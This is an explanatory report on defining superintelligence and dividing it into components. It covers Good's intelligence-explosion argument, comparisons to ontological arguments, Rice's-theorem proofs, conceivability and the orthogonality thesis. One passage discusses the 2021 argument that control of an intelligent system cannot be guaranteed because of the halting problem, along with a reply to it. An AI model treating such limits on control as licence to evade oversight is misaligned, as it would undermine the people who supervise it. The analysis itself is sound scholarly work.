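# Whether the Components of a Superintelligence Can Be Specified in Advance, and Whether Our Divisions of It Must Match Reality

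## The question and its terms

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Since nobody has one to examine, people who want to predict how it would behave define it, divide it into parts such as planning, memory or a model of the world, and draw conclusions from the parts. A decomposition is a division of a system into parts, made to explain, measure or predict the system. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed decompositions of intelligence, but they disagree about what sort of thing the parts are.

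Suppose two people each list the parts of a future superintelligence. One writes "reasoning, memory, planning". The other writes "a world model, a search process, a goal", where a world model is information that can be used to predict what the environment will do after each action, and a search process compares possible courses of action before one is chosen. Different facts would make the two lists correct. The items on the first list are things the system can do, so anyone could check for them by giving the finished system problems to solve. The items on the second are things inside the system, and checking for them would require looking inside and finding them at work. A system could plan well with or without a search process. It might compare thousands of sequences of actions, or it might have met so many similar problems that it produces a suitable plan at once, without comparing any.

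Both kinds of list have been published. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, name ten abilities, including on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties. Both works concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), not superintelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching a well-educated adult. Yuan and Chua (2026), in *Situation Perception*, come closer to a list of machinery. They argue that superintelligence depends on the ability to build, revise and act within internal simulations of possible worlds, and that this ability needs at least three components: abstract prediction, long-term compressed memory, and active learning guided by objectives. Memory appears here too, but calling it "compressed" makes a claim about how the system stores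 what it knows, which a list of abilities doesn't need to do.

### What the definitions specify

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Most later definitions descend from this one. Good used it to argue that such a machine could design better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion", an argument that depends only on what the machine can achieve.

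Like Good, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence by what it achieves and leaves open what it is made of. His paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", which could be a digital computer, an ensemble of networked computers or cultured brain tissue. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the wording most people now use, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *AI as IA* (2025) quotes his accompanying remark that this definition is "noncommittal about how the superintelligence is implemented".

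More recent definitions change the level of performance required but still define superintelligence by performance. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It allows that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances running in parallel. In 1998, Bostrom had excluded companies and the scientific community because he did not consider them intellects, but he allowed networked computers to count. These definitions do not specify whether a superintelligence is one system or many, or what its parts are.

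The omission is easiest to see in the measure from which Genewein and colleagues take their bearings, the Legg-Hutter score, named after Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates it, so a simple environment counts for more than a complicated one. The formula represents the agent only by its policy π, the rule that determines its next action after any possible history. Two machines that act alike in every possible situation therefore get the same score, even if one is made of neat modules and the other is an enormous table of answers.

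There is at least one exception to the pattern. *Emergence of Superintelligence from Collective Near-Critical Dynamics in Reentrant Neural Fields* (2026) defines superintelligence by how its internal dynamics are organised, with overall activity stable while a very large number of internal variables remain free to move. This definition describes the system's internals, but it does not establish whether a system with such dynamics outperforms anybody at anything.

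Good drew his views about the parts of an ultraintelligent machine from a theory of the brain, not from his definition. He concluded that the machine would have to give both memory and meaning some physical embodiment. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He wrote of the later ones, which other machines would design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

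In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) uses "savant" for software that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a protein-folding predictor. He argues that highly capable savant software for biotechnology must exist before superintelligence does, because it is a "mandatory component" of a system that by definition excels in all domains of interest. But the definition implies at most that a superintelligence can do what the biotechnology software does. It does not imply that a separable piece of software inside the system does this, just as a person can multiply well without a calculator in the head, and still less that people could have had that piece earlier and used it by itself. Even the weaker conclusion is not quite certain, since Bostrom wrote "virtually all" domains, and Sotos's own diagram shows a superintelligence that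 fails to beat humans in three domains out of twenty. Dangerous specialised software may well arrive first, but the argument for that has to rest on how biotechnology and computing are developing.

### Four things "component" can mean

Sotos moves from what a system can do to what it contains, and the word "component" makes this shift hard to notice. Writers on intelligence use the word for at least four things, and memory can be any of them: a capacity, a statistical factor, a mechanism or a level of organisation.

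A capacity is something a system can do, described without saying how the system does it. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues define long-term memory storage as the ability to "stably acquire, consolidate, and store new information from recent experiences". An examiner can test for it by asking the system for the name of someone it met yesterday, or for a copy of a layout from an earlier conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues also count working memory, which holds and manipulates information in current attention, and long-term retrieval, the fluency and precision with which a system recalls stored knowledge, as memory capacities.

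A statistical factor describes a population of test-takers, not any one person. Psychologists give many tests to many people and use factor analysis to summarise the correlations between scores with a few unobserved variables, called factors. Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of capacities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which draws on such work to arrange human abilities into general, broad and narrow levels. They list three memory capacities, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) uses two CHC factors for memory. It matches working memory to short-term memory and places long-term storage under a factor that combines storage with retrieval. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, also separates storage from retrieval, but admits that this is because consolidating information and retrieving it with a cue are different processes,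 not because the factor structure separates them.

A factor also appears only if the test-takers differ. If a thousand identical copies of one program take the same tests and all remember equally well, their scores will not vary, so no memory factor can appear even though every copy has a memory.

A mechanism is an internal part or process that produces a capacity. For example, a chatbot may correctly recall yesterday's conversation because somebody feeds the old text back into its context window, the stretch of text that the model can process at once. It may instead rely on a separate program that searches a database of past conversations, or the experience may have changed the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a proper long-term memory might take the form of an add-on module that continually makes such changes to the weights. The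 chatbot gives the same answer in each case, so we can distinguish the mechanisms only by interfering with the system. Reynolds points out that if the context window is disabled, a system that relied on it for a user's preferences forgets everything.

Hendrycks and colleagues regard the long context window as a workaround for missing long-term storage, and their complaint mixes two senses of "component", as an ability and as a mechanism. They object that the method fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context, which is a claim about ability that longer tests could settle. They also object that workarounds hide defects in the system's "cognitive machinery", which is a claim about mechanism. If a window did one day hold months of context efficiently and reliably, a list of mechanisms might still give grounds for calling it a fake memory, but a list of abilities would not.

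Mechanisms also need not correspond one-to-one with capacities. Reynolds describes human intelligence as a set of abilities together with the mechanisms that maintain them under strain. For instance, when stress weakens working memory, a person redirects attention and relies more on long-term knowledge. Because a mechanism like that serves many abilities at once, a list of abilities would omit it.

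A level of organisation is a degree of detail at which one can describe the whole system, not a part of that system. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) summarises the best-known scheme, in which the vision scientist David Marr separated the theory of a task from the algorithm that carries it out and the hardware that runs the algorithm. Applied to the memory of a name, the scheme gives three descriptions of one memory, not three components. The task is to produce the name when the face appears. The algorithm might store the name and face as a pair and complete the pair from either half, and the hardware might be a set of altered connections.

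Good's theory of memory also works at a particular level, that of groups of neurons. It adapts the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that neurons which repeatedly fire together come to act as a unit. One neuron can belong to many such groups, so a researcher may find the memory of a name in a group but not in any single neuron. Bakshi considers a wider range of levels, across computation, evolution, law and economics, and holds that general intelligence has preconditions in institutions and incentives. If that is correct, some requirements for general intelligence are real but can't be found inside the machine.

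The distinction between capacity and mechanism is the most important of these for reasoning about superintelligence. Capacities follow almost directly from the definition, since a system that beats people in virtually all domains of interest will almost certainly reason, remember and plan. But practical proposals often depend on mechanisms. A plan to learn what the system expects by inspecting its world model, or to make it safe by leaving out its goal, assumes that the system has a corresponding part to inspect or leave out.

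### Three separate questions

This report separates three questions: whether a definition of superintelligence gives any reason to think one can exist, whether anyone can list its parts before it exists, and whether each part on such a list must correspond to a distinct mechanism inside it. People easily confuse these questions, treating a clear definition as proof that superintelligence is possible, or a clear list of parts as an explanation of how it works. A simpler machine shows that the questions are separate.

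An engineer in the year 1600 could define a "rapid multiplier" as a device that returns the product of any two hundred-digit numbers within a second. The definition gives no reason to believe that such a device is possible. The engineer could just as easily define a device that prints every prime number within a second, which is impossible because there are infinitely many primes. Yet whether or not anyone ever builds a rapid multiplier, the engineer can already work out that it would have to register every digit of both numbers, because changing any one digit changes the product.

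The engineer might go further and list the parts of the job as taught in school: multiply the single digits, shift, carry, add. This list predicts every answer correctly. But a program can multiply large numbers using the Fourier transform, without ever forming the table of single-digit products that the school method requires. For that program, the engineer's list is an as-if description, one that predicts a system's behaviour correctly although the parts it lists do not exist inside the system.

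So a "no" about existence left open whether the parts could be listed, and a partial "yes" about listing did not show that the list would match the system's actual mechanisms. These questions are independent in other ways too. Even if nobody can list the parts of a superintelligence beforehand, its mechanisms may turn out to be few and distinct, and a list made after it exists may match them exactly. A list that need not match the mechanisms may still work very well as a list of things to test. And if a definition gives no reason to believe in a superintelligence, that is not evidence against one.

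Listing the components of a superintelligence requires a standard for what belongs on the list. Bakshi counts a property as required only if its absence would prevent a system from being generally intelligent across some non-trivial class of domains. With this and three further criteria, Bakshi reduces thirty candidates to twenty-three, and calls the result a map of candidates, not a closed catalogue. But humans are the only known case of general intelligence, and observing a single case cannot separate what any such system needs from what people merely happen to have. Bakshi relies on the standard of necessity to make that separation, but whether each item meets the standard remains to be shown.

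Several kinds of evidence bear on different questions. Conceptual analysis works out what follows from the meaning of a concept, without new observation. It can show that a definition contradicts itself, so that nothing could satisfy it, and it can clarify what a claim about parts commits its author to. A necessity theorem is a proof that any system that performs well enough on stated tasks must have a stated property. Within the limits of its assumptions, it bears on whether the components can be listed in advance. It bears on whether our divisions must match reality only if the property is a mechanism and not a redescription of the performance. The record of earlier lists is evidence of how well people have done at naming the required parts of a machine that nobody had yet built.

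Test scores, of people or of machines, measure capacities, and researchers can derive factors from a large enough collection of scores. Scores alone are weak evidence about mechanisms, because different mechanisms can produce the same scores. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the same observations fit several decompositions. Experiments inside neural networks test most directly whether a decomposition matches reality, since the experimenter can look for a proposed part, alter it and see whether the behaviour changes as the decomposition predicts. But these experiments require an existing network, and any conclusion about a superintelligence that nobody has built depends on a further argument that it will resemble the networks already studied.

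## Whether defining superintelligence shows that it can exist

A definition of superintelligence states what a system would have to do to count as one. Philosophers have argued for almost a thousand years about whether a definition can also show that the thing defined exists, starting with an argument for the existence of God. In 2021 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared the case for self-improving machines to that argument. If the comparison is fair, people who predict an intelligence explosion have mistaken a definition of superintelligence for evidence that it can exist.

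### Anselm's argument and its critics

An ontological argument tries to prove that something exists from reason alone, without observing the world. Anselm of Canterbury proposed the first one in his *Proslogion* of 1078. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* presents it, his reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. God is, by definition, a being than which no greater can be conceived.
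2. Suppose that no such being exists.
3. Then we can conceive of something greater, namely a being with all the same qualities that also exists.
4. That contradicts the definition, so the supposition in step 2 must be false.
5. Therefore God exists.

Anselm's contemporary Gaunilo replied with a parody about an island than which no greater island can be conceived. An island that exists is greater than one that doesn't, so by Anselm's reasoning this perfect island must exist. Nobody believes this, and the same reasoning would "prove" that a perfect horse or a perfect computer exists. The parody is good evidence that Anselm's argument contains a mistake, although it doesn't show where the mistake is.

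Immanuel Kant rejected step 3, which treats existence as a quality that makes a thing greater. He held that existence is not a real predicate, meaning it adds nothing to the description of a thing. A hundred coins in my pocket and a hundred coins I imagine have the same description. When I say that the coins exist, I mean that something in the world fits that description.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about arguments that include existence in a definition. Suppose I define a "Martian superintelligence" as a superintelligence that exists on Mars today. By definition, a Martian superintelligence exists on Mars, but this means only that nothing counts as one unless it exists on Mars. I cannot drop the words "by definition" and conclude that there is one. Philosophers still disagree about whether any single objection defeats every ontological argument. Bertrand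 Russell remarked that it is much easier to be persuaded that these arguments are no good than to say exactly what is wrong with them.

René Descartes argued that a supremely perfect being must exist. Gottfried Leibniz was sympathetic to the argument but thought that one must first show that the idea of such a being is consistent. He tried to show this himself by arguing that perfections cannot be analysed into parts, so nobody could ever demonstrate a conflict between them.

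His demand is a useful check on any definition, and Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, read literally, fails it. The machine must far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. But a careful adult never loses at noughts and crosses, so no machine can far surpass one at that game, and nothing can satisfy the definition. Bostrom's wording, "virtually all domains of interest", avoids the problem because it allows exceptions.

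Meeting Leibniz's demand shows only that a thing is logically possible. Some philosophers argue from there to God's existence by adding the premise that God exists in every possible world if he exists in any. An opponent who starts from the claim that God is absent from at least one possible world can use the same premise to conclude that he does not exist. Nobody thinks that a machine exists in every possible world, so a consistent definition of superintelligence leaves open whether it exists.

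### Whether Good argued like Anselm

The Mac Observer's *The Singularity* reports that Chiang's *New Yorker* essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, compares the idea that computers could make themselves ever smarter to an ontological argument. It also reproduces his separate doubt about how far anyone can optimise a system for every possible situation at once, including new ones. Chiang observes that an intelligence explosion would require there to be essentially no limit to such optimisation. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, quotes his view that the idea looks less plausible the more we scrutinise its implicit assumptions.

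Good's argument, the original case for an intelligence explosion, takes up a single paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It can be set out in five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
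4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So people need never invent anything again after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to control it.

The definition and step 2 nearly establish step 3, but step 3 is conditional. If an ultraintelligent machine exists, it can design better machines. It is also true that if somebody runs a mile in three minutes, that person holds the world record, but this gives us no reason to think that anybody can do so.

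Even the conditional has a gap. For an intelligence explosion to follow, "better" in step 3 has to mean better than the ultraintelligent machine itself. But Good's definition compares the machine with individual people. If thousands of people worked for decades to build it, the machine could be a better designer than each of them and still be unable to improve on what they achieved together. The definition from Genewein and colleagues closes this gap by requiring a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts. That requirement is harder to meet, so anyone who adopts it to secure step 3 needs more evidence that such a machine is possible.

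Anyone who grants that an ultraintelligent machine is coming also grants, by definition, that machine design can be improved far beyond the human level. If the best machine people can design is already about as good as physics allows, then no machine could far surpass people at designing machines, so none would be ultraintelligent. Good's reasoning comes closest to Anselm's here, because a substantial claim about the world enters through the meaning of a word.

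But Good's argument that the machine will exist is separate from his definition of it. Unlike Anselm's argument, it relies on estimates of cost, timing and probability. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* he calls it "fairly probable" that if people could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He introduces his conclusions as mainly his own opinions, and the first is that the arrival of such a machine within the twentieth century is "more probable than not".

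An earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), is more explicit about what could go wrong. Good suggested that the main problem is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One could then probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and a small percentage more would buy "the baby Newton and better". People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He also wrote that his expectations might be wrong, and that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling" that would leave us with machines that are merely very useful for tasks like retrieving information and translating languages. He thought it "odds on" that there is no such ceiling.

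No ultraintelligent machine had appeared by the end of 1978 or of the twentieth century. Good's forecasts could fail in this way because they were claims about the world, which is a reason to reject Chiang's comparison as far as existence is concerned. The forecasts were not very well supported. The step from lizard to baby assumes that intelligence grows with the amount of machinery, but Good mentions in a note that a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, as businesses and countries can. He preferred other explanations for why people are not cleverer. Neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise, and a larger head might make us top-heavy. If he was right, a machine would escape both limits.

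The comparison is a stronger objection to the word "unquestionably" in step 4. The definition doesn't specify how much better each new machine would be than the last, or how long each would take to design.

### Whether intelligence can keep growing

Step 4 assumes that a machine could increase its intelligence and then use the gain to increase it further. The economist Robin Hanson questioned this by substituting "betterness" for "intelligence". Suppose somebody discovers a general theory of betterness and uses it to become a better person, including a better theorist of betterness. They then improve the theory, which leads to further improvements, and before long everything is much better. Nobody expects this to happen, because better bridges, better soup and better marriages have very little in common. Hanson suggests that a general theory of intelligence would be much the same.

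The analogy works only if mental abilities have as little in common as bridges and soup. Scott Alexander argues that they have a good deal in common in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), which defends talk of an intelligence explosion against the charge that it treats intelligence as a mysterious essence. He sees concepts as bundles of useful correlations. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" is shorthand for many narrower claims, such as that Tyson would beat her at wrestling, lifting weights and gripping things. We use the shorthand because these claims are nearly always true or false together. The shorthand can fail: if Tyson boxes better than Arnold Schwarzenegger but lifts less, there may be no answer to which of them is stronger. And if arm strength did not correlate with grip strength or with winning fights, it would be better to give up the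 word "strength".

Intelligence passes the same test. Alexander reports a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT, the American university admissions test, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. One score therefore accounts for roughly half of the variation in the other (0.72² ≈ 0.52). The correlation between the strength of a person's two hands is only slightly higher, at 0.76. Psychologists summarise such correlations across many tests with a general factor. Alexander adds that the language model GPT-4 beats its predecessor GPT-3 on both halves of the SAT, just as people beat chimpanzees.

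This is a good answer to the claim that "more intelligent" is meaningless, but a weaker one to the claim that intelligence cannot explode. Different kinds of strength correlate in people, yet no amount of training lets anyone lift ten tonnes. Alexander claims only that an explosion is coherent, and illustrates this with a box of steroids whose lid is so tight that only a strong person can open it. Opening the box makes that person stronger. But for their strength to keep growing, there would have to be another box that they are now just strong enough to open, and then another. Whether there is such a series of boxes for intelligence is an empirical question.

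In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version of Good's argument that can work without a definition of intelligence. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, summarises it in four steps: there is something like intelligence, many cognitive capacities correlate with it, these capacities might explode, and therefore intelligence might explode too. One such capacity could be skill at designing AI systems. If a system can use that skill to produce a system with more of it, and so on, and if other abilities continue to rise along with it, Good's conclusion follows.

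Chalmers's version makes it easier to see which premises need evidence. One is that the chosen capacity keeps amplifying itself. Another is that the correlations hold at levels nobody has observed, which they might not. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but a person three metres tall would probably struggle to run. Hutter reports that Chalmers listed failures of correlation among the possible obstacles, along with limits to possible intelligence, diminishing returns, and local maxima, which are designs that no small change can improve although a very different design would be better. A system that could improve itself might also never do so, because of a disaster, because people prevent it, or because nobody wants to. Chalmers and Hutter both consider this last possibility the most likely obstacle, though not a very likely one.

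How quickly a system improves depends on what it gets back when it spends its intelligence on improving itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the intelligence explosion, recasts Good's paragraph as a question about the growth rates of this "cognitive reinvestment". A version that Hutter takes from him concerns speed. Suppose that computing speeds double every two years, and that AI systems as capable as people take over the research. After two years their speed doubles, so the next two years' worth of work takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on. The total is

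2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and within those four years the speed has grown without limit. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent anything literally infinite, but thinks that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that the change could still be enormous.

The sum assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, the extra speed and the extra work cancel out, and each doubling still takes two years. If each takes four times as much, the doublings come more and more slowly.

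More generally, let I be a system's intelligence and suppose that its growth rate depends on I. If the rate is proportional to I², I becomes infinite in a finite time. If it is proportional to I, growth is exponential. If it is proportional only to the logarithm of I, intelligence at a late time T is roughly proportional to T log T, according to a post from the technology policy centre Princeton CITP. This is barely faster than linear growth. Between T = 1,000 and T = 10,000, for example, intelligence increases about thirteenfold while time increases tenfold. According to the post, it is very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess, though nobody can know for sure. This possibility is enough to cast doubt on Good's "unquestionably".

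Parts of the work that do not speed up would also limit how much faster the process could get. If a tenth of the time needed to develop a new system is spent building chip factories or waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinking would make development only ten times faster.

All these objections concern the speed of growth, and superintelligence could exist without an explosion. Human researchers might build it after centuries of slow improvements. Hanson's doubts are about how fast and where the growth would happen. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, describes him as one of the most informed critics of a "local" explosion, in which one AI system and a small team start with tiny resources, find a big innovation in software architecture and rapidly pull ahead. Someone who thinks this is unlikely can still expect superintelligence to emerge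 gradually from AI work across the whole world.

### A proof that assumes existence

One well-known line of proof about superintelligence assumes that a superintelligence exists, so it does not show that one can exist. Theorems about superintelligence can give the impression that it must be possible, because it seems odd to prove things about something that could not exist.

The proof uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of computers. The theorem concerns properties of the function a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input. Such a property is trivial if every program has it or no program has it. If the property is not trivial, no program can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

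Suppose a detector program could determine whether any given program is superintelligent. Let S be a superintelligent program. For any other program M, we can write a combined program that first runs M and then, if M finishes, behaves exactly like S. If M finishes, the combined program is superintelligent. If M runs forever, the combined program never answers anything, so it isn't. We could therefore use the detector to determine whether M finishes. But Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every M (the unsolvability of the halting problem), so the detector can't exist.

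We could not have written the combined program without S. If no superintelligent program exists, the property is trivial, and a perfect detector only has to answer "no" every time. The proof therefore shows that superintelligence is undecidable if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Because the proof assumes that a superintelligent program exists, it can't be evidence that one does. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) starts from the statement that the programs of intelligent machines are a subset of all Turing machines. This would be true even if there were no intelligent machines, because the empty set is a subset of every set.

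"Exists" also has a weaker meaning here than in engineering. For any finite list of questions with correct answers, there mathematically exists a program that stores all the answers and prints the right one on request, even if nobody could ever find it or the universe has no room for it. A mathematician can therefore grant that superintelligent programs exist in this sense for finite lists of tasks, but that gives an engineer no reason to think one can be built.

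Fox also disputes the theorem's scope. Alfonseca and colleagues had argued in 2021 that nobody could guarantee control over an intelligent system in general, because such a guarantee would solve the halting problem. Fox replies that Rice's theorem does not cover every property of a machine. Some machines have exactly a hundred internal states and others don't, and a program can check this by counting. Running time also falls outside the theorem, because two programs can give the same outputs at very different speeds. A machine that needs a billion years to answer each question would hardly count as a superintelligence, so a definition might include a deadline. Such a definition describes more than the function computed, so Rice's theorem does not directly apply to it.

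### Evidence that bears on existence

The best evidence that general intelligence is possible is that people have it. A human brain is a physical object that learns languages, proves theorems and runs companies, so the laws of physics allow general intelligence. Evolution produced the brain without anyone understanding how to build one.

Getting from brains to machines requires another premise, that a computer can do what a brain does. Hutter assumes this on the grounds that a Turing machine can calculate everything in nature. Fox supports it by arguing that, as far as we know, quantum mechanics governs every physical process, quantum computers can simulate any quantum system, and ordinary computers can simulate quantum computers. Simulating a quantum computer on an ordinary one may take exponentially longer than running the original, so the argument shows that a computer could reproduce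 a brain in principle, but not that it could do so in a useful amount of time.

The evidence for the further step from human intelligence to superintelligence is less direct. One route is speed. If a computer could reproduce a good scientist's thinking, a computer a hundred times faster could do a century of that thinking in a year. Another route is to run many copies, since software is easy to copy. Neither route is certain to work, because some problems may need better ideas and not just more thinking. Still, the limits Good mentioned, such as the weight of the head, are limits on human bodies, and it would be a strange coincidence if they had stopped evolution exactly at the highest level of intelligence that physics allows.

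The known limits on computation don't rule out superintelligence either. Fox holds that no machine, however intelligent, can break the laws of physics or compute a function that a Turing machine can't. As far as anyone knows, people can't do these things either, so a machine could greatly surpass us without doing them.

There is also direct evidence from machines. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), on the news site Understanding AI, reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had defeated mathematicians since 1859. He found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is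 written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The result shows that machines can do more than repeat what the best human mathematicians could already do.

One such case shows that a machine can exceed people in some domain, but it is much weaker evidence that a machine can exceed them in virtually all domains. Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a computer can check a proof, so the system gets immediate feedback on whether it has succeeded, which isn't possible with a peace negotiation or a child's upbringing. We also hear about this proof because it is so impressive, and somebody picked out for an extreme achievement in one field is usually less extreme in others. Alexander gives the example of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion,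 who scored 135 on an IQ test. That score puts him in the top one per cent of people but probably below some professors at the local university.

Because abilities are correlated, success in mathematics is some evidence of ability elsewhere, but the correlations are imperfect. Alexander expects very large and well-trained systems to be smarter than people in many ways, but doubts that they will be smarter in every way, since people do not beat even chimpanzees at everything. An editor's note to Good's essay of 1962 suggests that people might keep an advantage in fields where useful clues come from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The editor had psychical research in mind. If there are only a few such fields, a machine that lags behind us in them could still be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, though it would not be ultraintelligent by Good's.

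## What can be known about possible minds by analysing concepts

A definition of superintelligence does not show that one can exist, but people still use conceptual analysis to work out what one would be like. How much support their conclusions need depends on what they claim. For example, "a superintelligence could have any goal" might mean only that the idea contains no contradiction, or it might be a warning about machines that people are likely to build.

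### Four claims about a hypothetical mind

Take a mind that never forgets anything it perceives. Someone might make four kinds of claim about it, which generally get harder to establish:

- **Consistency:** the description contains no contradiction.
- **Possibility:** such a mind could exist.
- **Universality:** every such mind has some further property.
- **Likelihood:** the minds of this kind that people will probably build have that property.

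We can support the claim of consistency by describing an example that fits, such as a mind that records every perception in an endless notebook. But such a mind could exist in our universe only if the laws of physics allow it. As far as physicists know, a finite region with limited energy can hold only a limited amount of information, so a mind of limited size could not remember everything forever. A mind that remembers everything for a hundred years might be possible.

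A universal claim needs a proof. For example, after n yes-or-no perceptions there are 2ⁿ possible histories, so any mind that can tell them all apart must be capable of at least 2ⁿ different internal states, whatever it is made of. Whether the perfect memories that people build will be text files or changes to a neural network is a question of likelihood. The answer depends on what engineers know how to make and what it costs, which nobody can work out from the meaning of "memory".

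One possible mind that lacks a property refutes the claim that every possible mind has it. But we learn almost nothing from it about how likely a mind is to lack that property. For example, a fair coin could land heads a hundred times in a row, but this is very unlikely.

### Whether what we can conceive is possible

Philosophers often argue that something is possible because they can conceive of it. On the weakest version of this argument, something is conceivable if we cannot find a contradiction in it. But failing to find a contradiction is poor evidence that something is possible. For more than three centuries, nobody could find a contradiction in the supposition that Fermat's Last Theorem was false. The theorem turned out to be true, and since mathematical truths could not have been otherwise, it could never have been false.

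The philosopher Stephen Yablo sets a stricter standard. According to *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete*, which defends a version of his view, we are justified in judging that something is possible if we can imagine a world that we take to verify it. Chalmers adds that it must be possible to fill in any missing details of the imagined situation without contradiction, and that better reasoning must not overturn our description of it. If we imagine newspapers reporting that Fermat's Last Theorem is false, we have imagined evidence against the theorem but not a world in which it is false, because the newspapers might be wrong.

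Chalmers also limits what follows when we do meet these conditions. We can conceive of an object that travels a billion metres per second, more than three times the speed of light. Perhaps such an object could exist in a world with different laws of nature, but it could not exist in ours. So even if he is right that careful conceiving is a guide to possibility in this broad sense, we can't use it to determine what anyone could build.

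Peter van Inwagen is more sceptical. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) summarises his view that we know many claims about what is possible in everyday life and science, but cannot even reasonably believe such claims when they are remote from ordinary experience, such as the claim that souls could exist without bodies. He compares judging what is possible to judging distance by eye. People can tell roughly how far away a tree is, but those who judged the distance of the stars in the same way were wildly wrong.

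One of van Inwagen's examples is transparent iron. He thinks philosophers who believe they can conceive of it are fooling themselves, because somebody can picture a heavy, clear pane and call it iron without working out how iron atoms could let light through.

*Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* objects that the same reasoning threatens everyday knowledge. I know that my cup could have been on another shelf, though I can't describe that world down to the last molecule. There must be some limit to the detail we need, and a sensible one is that we can leave out details when we have good reason to think they make no difference. We have good reason in the case of the cup because we have seen cups on many shelves, but we have no similar experience of minds far beyond ours.

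People often imagine a superintelligence as a machine that cures diseases, wins every argument and proves theorems that nobody else can. A screenwriter can write that scene without knowing the cure or the proof, so, like the newspaper reports, it contains only evidence of superintelligence. We do better if we start from something familiar, such as many fast copies of a good scientist. We can imagine a good deal about how they would work, and Yablo could reasonably accept that we have imagined a possible world, though van Inwagen could still ask what would make them so fast.

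It is harder to imagine a mind whose thoughts are too complicated for us to follow. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so people can never fully understand a mind with far more of them. This conclusion is too strong if understanding requires only grasping general principles, since we understand how a calculator works without picturing each of its states. But if imagining such a mind requires imagining its thoughts in detail, we cannot do it.

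Neither side of this dispute gives us a way to show by imagination alone that a superintelligence could exist in our universe, so the case for that still rests on evidence about brains and computers.

### Separating intelligence from goals

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) proposed in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that almost any level of intelligence, including superintelligence, could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. The name compares intelligence and final goals to the perpendicular axes of a graph, where a position on one axis doesn't determine the position on the other. Bostrom's examples include machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to make as many paperclips as possible.

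It is easy to show that these descriptions are consistent, because Bostrom defines "intelligence" as roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, without restricting what the ends are. The separation of ability from motivation therefore follows from his definition and is not a discovery about minds.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes the same choice openly. He notes that a well-known definition of intelligence, the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks, combines understanding how to perform a task with being motivated to use that understanding. He uses "intelligence" only for the understanding. One reader liked this distinction but pointed out that if we look only at behaviour, a system probably needs some competence before we can detect any goals. For example, someone who moves chess pieces at random because they don't know the rules gives no sign of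 whether they want to win. So we can separate ability from motivation in words without knowing whether a particular system has separate parts for them.

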